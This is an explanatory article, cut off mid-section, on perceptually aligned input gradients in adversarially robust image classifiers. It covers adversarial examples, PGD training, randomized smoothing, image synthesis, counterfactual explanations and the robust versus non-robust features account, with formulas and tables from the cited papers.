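# Perceptually aligned input gradients in adversarially robust models, and training by gradient regularization

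## What is an input gradient, and what does adversarial training do?

The input gradient of an image classifier measures how quickly its output changes as each pixel changes. In networks trained to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors, a picture of this gradient tends to follow edges and shapes that people recognise, while in ordinary networks it looks like noise.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed the contrast on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and part of ImageNet (larger photographs). Later papers call the phenomenon "perceptually aligned gradients". *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) describes it as a qualitative trait that had no numerical measure yet.

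### Scores, losses and their gradients

A classifier takes an image $x$, which is just a long list of numbers (one per pixel, or three per pixel in colour), and assigns it to one of $C$ classes. A neural network first computes a class score, or logit, $z_c$ for every class. These scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

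$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The prediction is the class with the highest score. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction is given the correct label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. This loss is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls to zero. Standard training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss on unmodified examples.

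The training algorithm uses backpropagation to differentiate the loss with respect to the parameters, working backwards through the network layer by layer. The input gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, computed by continuing backpropagation to the input while holding the parameters fixed. It has one entry per input value, so you can display it as an image.

Researchers use two versions of it. Tsipras and colleagues show the gradient of the loss. Others differentiate the score of a single class. Writing out the derivative of the cross-entropy shows how the two relate:

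$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \nabla_x z_j$$

The loss gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the score gradients of all the classes, with a negative weight on the correct class. Every weight approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches one, so a network that is right and very confident has a loss gradient close to zero, even at an image where its score gradients are large.

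### From gradient to saliency map

Reading a gradient as an explanation predates the current generation of deep networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed the gradient of the predicted probability as a "local explanation vector". The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly.

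The vectors are local, so they can point in different directions for different examples. In one test case, Baehrens and colleagues used a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. For *Iris setosa*, which has smaller petals than versicolor, the vectors pointed towards larger petals. For *Iris virginica*, they pointed towards smaller ones. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference. Baehrens and colleagues also noted that where the probability is flat, the vector is zero and explains nothing.

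*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought the method to deep image classifiers. It starts from a linear model, $z_c = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight shows how much influence its pixel has. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function whose weights are the input gradient. To get a saliency map, an image that shows how much each pixel matters to a prediction, the paper computes the gradient of the class score with one backward pass, takes absolute values, and keeps the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

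They preferred the class score to the softmax probability because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. When they generated synthetic images, maximising the probability produced worse images than maximising the score.

These maps contain information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with a network trained without location labels, and got a 46.4% error rate, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Part of that result came from a colour-segmentation step, though, which filled in the object from a few bright patches. The raw maps look rough, and a recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), still warns that they tend to be noisy.

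Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, observed that few researchers looked at the raw gradients of image classifiers, and that many used techniques to smooth them instead. They thought this might be a mistake. An attacker uses the raw gradient, so a smoothed map may hide background pixels to which the network is sensitive. On this view, the noise in the raw gradient reflects a real property of the network, possibly the same one that makes it easy to fool.

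### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made them for deep networks by searching for a barely visible change that maximised the prediction error. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on a different part of the data.

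The limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, and it means nothing until somebody says how to measure the change $\delta$. Two measures dominate:

- Under an L-infinity budget, no input value may move by more than $\epsilon$, but all of them may move at once.
- Under an L2 budget, the Euclidean length of $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) may not exceed $\epsilon$, so a big change to one pixel leaves less room for the rest.

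With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Tsipras and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, or four steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image. Their L2 budget was 0.314. The two limits differ because changing all 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 stays within the L-infinity budget but produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 0.87, which exceeds the L2 budget. Neither budget captures what people care about. Ganz and colleagues point out that the ideal set would contain every change that leaves a human observer's answer the same, and that nobody knows how to define this set rigorously.

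The quickest way to find an adversarial example uses the input gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input value by exactly $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, this perturbation changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet classifier at the time.

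Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats a smaller version of the same step. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, and moves a short distance $\alpha$ uphill on the loss. If the result lies outside the budget, the attack replaces it with the nearest point inside (this is the projection), and then it computes a fresh gradient and goes again. For an L-infinity budget the update is

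$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

where $\Pi$ clips every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. For L2 the step can follow the gradient itself, and the projection shortens $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ if it has grown too long. The word "descent" is a little confusing here, since the attack climbs the loss (it descends the negative of it).

### Adversarial training

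Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this attack into a training method. Standard training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst version of each example that the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

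The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. For each batch, the algorithm freezes the parameters, runs PGD on every image, and then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the original labels. Every PGD step needs its own backward pass, so training with seven steps takes several times as much computation as standard training.

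Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the method depends on PGD getting close to the solution. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The attacks ended at many different points but with very similar losses. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks will not find points with much higher loss, but it does not prove that no such points exist.

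A standard MNIST network's accuracy dropped from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step attack at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. After adversarial training, the network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the hardest PGD attack tested. CIFAR-10 was much harder. A standard network scored 95.2% on clean images, while an adversarially trained one scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

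This last figure is a robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A robust network keeps most of its accuracy under such perturbations, and the 2017 CIFAR-10 model barely meets that standard. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the budget. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under several attacks with the same budget. It got 56.3% under a weak attack and 46.9% under their strongest.

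Adversarial training is still used, and not only for security. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) describes training a classifier against PGD to guide images towards a chosen class, because the gradients of robust classifiers tend to produce changes that people find convincing.

### How much damage a small perturbation can do

The input gradient also gives an estimate of how vulnerable a network is at a given image. Write $g$ for the loss gradient $\nabla_x L$. For a small perturbation, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

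$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

so the worst perturbation is whichever $\delta$ within the budget makes $g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$ largest.

Under an L-infinity budget each entry of $\delta$ is free to vary separately, and the best choice is $\epsilon$ with the same sign as $g_i$. The loss then rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which is $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient. Under an L2 budget the length of $\delta$ is fixed and only its direction is open. A dot product is largest when the two vectors are parallel, so $\delta$ points along $g$ and the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the L2 norm. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the general rule:

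$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\approx\; \epsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The norm on the right is the dual of the norm that defines the budget.

Take an image with only four pixels, a loss gradient of (0.5, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and a budget of 0.1.

| Budget | Worst perturbation | Dual norm of the gradient | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | L1: 0.8 | 0.08 |
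| L2, 0.1 | (0.094, −0.019, 0.019, −0.019) | L2: 0.529 | about 0.053 |

The three faint pixels contribute 0.03 of the 0.08 under L-infinity, but only about 0.006 of the 0.053 under L2. A real image has thousands of faint pixels, and under L-infinity their contributions add up. If the 3,072 derivatives of a CIFAR-10 image averaged 0.01 in size, an attack with a budget of 8/255 would raise the loss by almost 1. Random noise of the same size raises the loss far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

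Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the combined effect of a huge number of tiny changes that all push the model's output in the same direction. They illustrated this with logistic regression, a linear classifier for which the one-step attack is the worst possible. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and the attack raised that to 99%. The perturbation did not look related to 3s or 7s.

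If the identity holds, adversarial training should reduce the dual norm of the loss gradient, and one might try penalising that norm directly. But the identity concerns only the gradient's size, and shuffling the four entries in the example changes neither norm. It therefore gives a reason to expect robust networks to have small gradients, but not to expect those gradients to look like a bird or a dog.

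It also fails when the loss surface is strongly curved within the budget. Qin and colleagues measured the largest gap between the true loss and its linear approximation:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta\right|$$

The change in loss is at most $|g \cdot \delta| + \gamma$, so a small gradient protects a network only if $\gamma$ is small too. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, networks trained against one or two steps of PGD had a $\gamma$ of around 10, which is large given that guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ fell to around 0.1. The networks trained with one or two steps had learned a jagged loss surface on which gradient attacks get stuck, a problem called gradient obfuscation, but a stronger attack could still find adversarial examples.

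A vanishing gradient can mislead in the same way. Ross and Doshi-Velez looked at networks trained by defensive distillation, which trains a network on an earlier network's softened probabilities. On MNIST the loss gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the one-step attack left the images unchanged. But perturbations generated using another network easily fooled the distilled ones.

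How well the linear picture describes ordinary networks is less settled. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks in different ways and found that average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, but they attacked with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly more non-linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones, and treats this as a refutation of Goodfellow's account. That seems too strong to me as a matter of logic

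A path can cross many linear pieces while the slope barely changes, so the number of pieces does not measure the approximation's error. A more direct reason for caution is that, as Mądry and colleagues increased the budget, the perturbations their attack found correlated less and less with the gradient at the original image, and some even pointed against it.

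## How do the gradients of robust networks differ from those of standard ones?

Robust networks became interesting outside security because of the pattern of their input gradients, meaning which pixels have large entries and with which signs.

### The first pictures

On each dataset, Tsipras and colleagues compared a standard network with two adversarially trained ones, one under an L-infinity budget and the other under an L2 budget. Their ImageNet subset, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of the original classes into broad ones such as dog, frog and crab. The training budgets were 0.005 in L-infinity and 1 in L2 on Restricted ImageNet, and 0.3 and 1.5 on MNIST.

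For each network, they displayed the gradient of the loss at individual images with almost no processing. On the colour datasets they clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the rest to fit the display range, and on MNIST they coloured positive entries blue and negative ones red. The standard networks' gradients looked like static, while the robust networks' gradients followed the outlines of the object. Because of the rescaling, the pictures show the pattern of the gradients but not their size.

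They then followed the gradient further, running PGD from a test image to find the image with the highest loss within a budget far larger than the one used in training. The L2 budget was 40 on Restricted ImageNet, forty times the training budget, and 4.7 on CIFAR-10, about fifteen times the training budget. The L-infinity attack on MNIST was an exception and used the training budget of 0.3. The attack had no target class and only moved the image away from the correct label.

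Adversarial examples for a standard network looked like the original photo with noise added, while those for a robust network often looked like members of another class. The term "adversarial example" doesn't fit the second kind well, since a network that classifies an image as a dog when it now looks like a dog has hardly made a mistake. Blending the original photo with one of these images also gave plausible intermediate images, which had previously mostly required generative models.

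The result also makes it less likely that gradient obfuscation explains these networks' robustness. If following the gradient eventually turns a picture into a convincing example of another class, the gradient is clearly of some use to an attacker.

All of this evidence is visual, and Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory. They suggested that adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, so the changes it still responds to should look more meaningful to people.

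### Following the gradient from a seed image

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the second observation into a way of making images. They used a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and trained it adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 3.5 on Restricted ImageNet and 3 on the full ImageNet. To generate an image of class $y$, they chose a seed $x_0$ and ran PGD to lower the loss for that class:

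$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

The seed comes from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the real images of the class, so it's a blurry image with roughly the right colours in roughly the right places. PGD then took 60 steps, within an L2 budget of 30 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 budget is large enough to rewrite most of the picture, since the largest possible L2 distance between two CIFAR-10 images is about 55 (the square root of 3,072).

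The comparison used the Inception Score, which rates image quality higher when a separate classifier makes a confident prediction for each image and its predictions across all the images cover many classes. BigGAN and WGAN-GP, the two comparison methods, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

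| Dataset | Real training images | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.22 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

Santurkar and colleagues' method beat BigGAN's Inception Score on ImageNet with a classifier that was only 45% accurate, but the score probably overstates the quality of the samples. They pointed out that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks, so the classifier used to compute the score is likely to be overconfident about them. On the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, their method scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4 (lower is better).

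They tried the same approach on four other tasks:

- **Inpainting.** They replaced a square patch with the image's average colour, then ran PGD towards the correct class with a penalty for changing anything outside the patch. Some failures were plausible pictures that differed from the original, while others were obviously wrong.
- **Translation between two kinds of image**, such as horses and zebras, using a classifier trained only on those two.
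- **Super-resolution.** On Restricted ImageNet images shrunk eightfold, the reconstructions reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53, against 21.30 for ordinary bicubic interpolation. That is a tiny gain, and the case for the method rests mainly on its sharper-looking results.
- **Interactive editing**, which included turning sketches of animals into photo-like images and painting features such as grass onto a chosen region.

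In the task of translating images between horses and zebras, an L2-robust classifier added or removed stripes as intended. An L-infinity-robust classifier trained on the same photos seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and turning a zebra into a horse did not work as expected. A robust network's gradient can therefore lead towards something recognisable that has little to do with the object.

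The table also has no score for a standard classifier run from the same seeds, so it doesn't show how much of the quality comes from robustness and how much from the seed. Later methods combine the classifier with a dedicated generative model. For example, *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step.

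### Is adversarial training necessary?

These results all came from adversarial training, so the effect could have been a quirk of that method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, a different way to get a robust classifier. Take a network $f$ that outputs class probabilities, and replace its output at $x$ with the average output over many noisy copies of $x$:

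$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\nu)\right]$$

Here $\nu$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every input value. A small shift of $x$ barely changes the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the average very much. This gives a mathematical guarantee that adversarial training lacks. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest smoothed probabilities, the prediction stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

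$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.8$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, for instance, the radius is about 0.53. Nobody can compute the average exactly for a deep network, so in practice one samples the noise and gets a guarantee that holds with high probability.

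The gradient needs sampling too. Kaur and colleagues followed the average logit of the target class $t$, and estimated its gradient from $N = 20$ noisy copies at each step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[z_t(x+\nu)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x z_t(x+\nu_i)$$

They also tried the cross-entropy loss of the smoothed network, but images made with the logit resembled the target class better.

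The main experiment compared a standard network, an adversarially trained one and a smoothed one with $\sigma = 0.5$. The smoothed network was a ResNet-50 trained on images with added Gaussian noise and no adversarial examples. Each attack took 300 PGD steps towards a chosen class within an L2 budget of 40. Attacks on the standard network produced a grainy version of the starting image, even though the steps were four times as long. Attacks on both robust networks produced visible features of the target class.

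The smoothed network's images often lacked overall coherence, though. One synthesised "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. At a noise level of $\sigma = 0.25$, the attack scattered pieces of the target class around the image, while at $\sigma = 1$ it tended to produce a single object. Replacing the noise-trained network with one trained adversarially for smoothing made little visible difference.

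So adversarial training is not necessary for perceptually aligned gradients. It's less clear which part of randomized smoothing is responsible, because the smoothed network was trained with noise and its gradients are also averaged over noise. The paper doesn't test smoothing on a network trained without noise. Using one noisy copy per step instead of 20 made the images only slightly less developed, which suggests that averaging within a step isn't crucial. But taking 300 steps with fresh noise would itself amount to a kind of averaging.

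A related question is how much robustness the effect needs. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and tested each against ten steps of PGD.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
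| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients visibly matched the image at every training budget, including the smallest. Large untargeted attacks (32/255) on these networks turned an image of a cat into a dog and a truck into a car, while the same attacks on the standard network only added noise. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that a network can have aligned gradients without being highly robust.

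That's true at 8/255, where the network trained at 1/255 fails on more than 95% of images. But at 4/255, four times its training budget, it still classifies a third of them correctly, whereas the standard network gets almost none right. It has gained some robustness with no loss of clean accuracy. A better reading is that the visual change appears well before a network would pass a demanding robustness test. *MAGIC* (2022), an image-synthesis method, relies on this by using a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a low budget so that it stays accurate.

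Aggarwal and colleagues also looked for practical benefits. They trained networks on bird photographs using only species labels, then estimated a box around each bird, counting it as correct if its overlap with the true box exceeded half of their combined area. The standard network got 60.4% right. The smallest training budget raised this to 77.9%, but the next two gave 74.6% and 69.9%, and species accuracy fell from 81.1% to 70.0% across the range. If localisation reflects how well a network picks out the object, more robustness isn't always better.

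In another test, networks trained on photographs of house numbers had to classify MNIST digits without further training. Accuracy was 54.0% for the standard network and 76.0% for the robust network with a budget of 1/255, but adding a little Gaussian noise during training also raised it to 74.7%. The benefit seems to come from mild insensitivity to small changes, whichever method produces it. The test measures how well the features transfer and doesn't involve the input gradient.

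### Three meanings of one term

By this point "perceptually aligned gradients" meant different things in different papers. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, separated three:

1. The gradient at an image highlights the parts that matter to a person, or the parts that distinguish the class. Ganz and colleagues use the term this way.
2. Following the gradient for many steps produces features of the chosen class. This is how Kaur and colleagues use it.
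3. Gradients averaged over noisy copies of an image look sharper than the raw gradients of a standard network. The averaging technique is called SmoothGrad.

Srinivas and colleagues use the term for all three, since each involves the gradients of robust models. It's easy to construct cases where some of the three occur without the others, even though they look like one phenomenon.

A gradient can highlight an object if its large entries are in the right place, but generating an object also requires their signs and relative sizes to be right. Suppose the gradient for an image of a bird has large entries on the bird and tiny ones elsewhere, but the signs of the large entries are random. A saliency map would show the bird clearly because it takes absolute values, but changing the image along the gradient would cover the bird in speckle.

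Following a model's gradient can produce a recognizable object even when its saliency maps highlight the wrong part of a photo. In a linear classifier, the gradient of a class score is the same at every image. If the weights for the zebra class look like a zebra in the middle of the frame, following the gradient will produce a zebra there, but the saliency map for a photo with a zebra on the left will still highlight the middle. Generation also uses gradients at dozens or hundreds of points along a path, few of which are real photographs, so one good-looking gradient at a test image is weak evidence about the gradients along the rest of the path.

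A network can have a clean averaged gradient map and still be very easy to fool. The average gradient over noisy copies of an input equals the gradient of the averaged output, so a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, not of the original one. For example, the slope of $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ swings between −9 and 11. Averaged over noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, the slope is almost exactly 1, which is a fair description of the overall trend. But changing $x$ by about 0.03 can change $f(x)$ by 0.23, while the averaged slope predicts a change of only 0.03.

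The first meaning also combines two ideas, recognisable structure and relevance to the class. A gradient that traces a fence behind a horse is perceptually relevant because people recognise the fence, but the fence shouldn't help distinguish horses from zebras. The edge-like pictures from Tsipras and colleagues support the claim about recognisable structure, but they don't show that the network ignores the background, and the blue-sky classifier is a reason not to assume that it does.

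### A current use: explaining standard classifiers

Recent work on counterfactual explanations shows one way to use a robust network without replacing the classifier people care about. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that gets a different prediction, such as a photo of a cat altered just enough for the classifier to call it a dog. The usual recipe looks for an image $x$ that stays close to the original $x^*$ and gets the new label $y'$:

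$$\min_x \; r(x^*, x) + \lambda\, \ell(f(x), y')$$

Here $r$ is a distance, $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An adversarial attack solves the same kind of problem. If $r$ measures pixel differences, the solution for a standard classifier is often invisible noise, which doesn't help a person understand the classifier's decision.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use a robust network to get a better measure of the distance between images. The classifier they explain is a standard one, a VGG-19 in the main experiments. They use a separate ResNet-50, adversarially trained on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 3 and then frozen, only to measure distance. Two images count as close if they produce similar activations in several of its layers.

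The method searches for a whole path of images. A generator $g$ (StyleGAN2, a GAN) turns a vector $z$ into a picture, and the path is a sequence of such vectors from the original photo to a real example of the target class. The first 200 optimisation steps keep both ends fixed and minimise

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\left\| h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i)) \right\|_2^2$$

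where $h_k$ is the activation of layer $k$ in the robust network, $w_k$ adjusts for the layer's size and $\delta t$ is the spacing between points on the path. A minimum is approximately a geodesic, the shortest path under this distance. Another 300 steps release the far end and add the classification loss. At regular intervals the algorithm moves the end of the path to the closest point that the classifier already assigns to the target class, which pulls the counterfactual back towards the original photo.

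Tests of the method used animal faces, human faces and plant leaves. On animal faces, the counterfactuals changed the prediction 95% of the time, about as often as the four competing methods (92% to 98%). The more interesting comparison applies the simplest competing method, which adjusts $z$ to lower the classification loss and uses no distance, to either a standard or a robust classifier.

| Method | Classifier explained | FID | FID with robust features | Alignment score |
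|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | Standard | 25.4 | 39.7 | 0.17 |
| Classification loss only | Robust | 13.2 | 16.6 | 0.74 |
| Geodesic | Standard | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.89 |

The alignment score is the share of the change, measured in a robust network's features, that lies along directions the generator can produce locally. The first two rows differ only in the classifier, and they show numerically what the side-by-side pictures of 2018 and 2019 showed visually, that following a robust classifier's gradient gives more realistic images. This supports the second meaning of the term, although here the generator helps keep the images realistic. The geodesic method does better still, but it uses gradients of the robust network's internal features rather than of its class scores, so this is only indirect evidence about the gradients in the earlier pictures.

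The choice of distance measure also favours the method. Zaher and colleagues used a second robust network, an Inception-V3 that played no part in the optimisation, to measure how far each counterfactual had moved. On animal faces, the geodesic method averaged 0.31 and the next best 1.75. By L2 pixel distance, a competitor that penalises pixel changes directly did better (0.73 against 1.14). Using a separate network guards against overfitting to one model, but a method that minimises distance in robust features should be expected to do well when another robust network measures the distance. None of these scores comes from human judgements. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. The score for how close the counterfactuals lie to real examples of the target class is 0.74 in the main comparison and 0.42 in a later table for what appears to be the same default configuration, so small differences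 between methods deserve little weight.

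## Do robust networks drop features that people cannot see?

One possible explanation for the difference is that photographs may contain a huge number of faint patterns that each predict the label very slightly, and a standard network learns to add them up. A small perturbation can reverse patterns this faint, so under adversarial training they no longer help predict the label and the network stops using them. If this is right, the static in a standard network's gradient shows those patterns, and it disappears when the network stops relying on them.

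### A model with two kinds of feature

Tsipras and colleagues wrote down a toy version that is simple enough to solve exactly. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features, which lean towards the label by a tiny amount $\eta$:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

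With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.02$, a single weak feature is nearly useless, since its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.02y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its mean is two standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

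An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.04 can move every weak feature by 0.04 towards the wrong label. This is small compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1, but it moves their average from $0.02y$ to $-0.02y$, and accuracy drops to about 2.3%. The same attack can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.96. Its sign doesn't change, so a classifier that uses only this feature still gets 95%.

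The most accurate classifier uses everything. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the label is +1 are

$$2.94\,x_1 + 0.04\sum_{i=2}^{10{,}001} x_i$$

where 2.94 is $\ln(0.95/0.05)$ and 0.04 is $2\eta$. All three classifiers are linear, so the input gradient is simply the list of weights.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.04 | Gradient entry, strong feature | Gradient entry, each weak feature |
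|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Everything combined | 99.2% | about 9% | 2.94 | 0.04 |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 1 | 0 |

In the combined classifier, the gradient's entry for the strong feature is over 70 times larger than any other, but the weak features' entries together make up 400 of the gradient's total L1 norm of 403. The L1 norm determines how far an attack with an L-infinity budget can shift the log-odds. Here the attack shifts them by about 16, which outweighs the 8 that the weak features contribute on average.

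If the gradient were drawn as a picture, these weak entries would be an even grey, because every weak feature is positively correlated with the label. Real patterns are unlikely to be so uniform. If a random half of the weak features were negatively correlated with the label instead, the accuracies would stay the same, but the weak entries would be a random mixture of +0.04 and −0.04, which looks like static. The gradient of the classifier that uses only the strong feature would be one bright pixel on a blank background.

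Adversarial training finds this last classifier. The worst L-infinity perturbation of a linear classifier lowers the margin $y\,w \cdot x$ by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. A positive weight $w_i$ on a weak feature therefore adds $0.02w_i$ to the margin on average, but lets the attacker subtract $\epsilon w_i$. With a budget of 0.04, the attacker can subtract more than the weight adds, so training sets the weight to zero. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine. They also proved that no training method can avoid the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on this data distribution. With a strong feature that is right 95% of the time, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at a budget of $2\eta$, even with unlimited data.

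They looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier put weight on pixels that barely correlated with the label. Its accuracy was 92.1% on clean test images and 15.0% on images perturbed within an L-infinity budget of 0.2. The adversarially trained classifier put no weight on pixels below a certain correlation, and its accuracy on perturbed images was 74.7%. Its clean accuracy is reported as 70.1%, but accuracy can't be lower on clean images than on the worst perturbations of the same images, so one of these numbers must be wrong. Standard training on only the few best-correlated pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training, which fits the idea that weakly correlated features make the standard classifier vulnerable.

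### Separating the features in real images

Pixels are too crude as features for a photograph. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function $f$ from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes labelled ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

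$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature satisfies the left-hand condition but not the right-hand one. In the worked example, the strong feature and the rescaled average are almost equally useful, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.89. At a perturbation budget of 0.04, these fall to 0.86 and −0.89. Neither condition involves human perception, so non-robust features are invisible only to the extent that changes within the budget are too small for people to notice.

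Nobody can list the features of a deep network's training data, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to filter them. They started with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to $x$:

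$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

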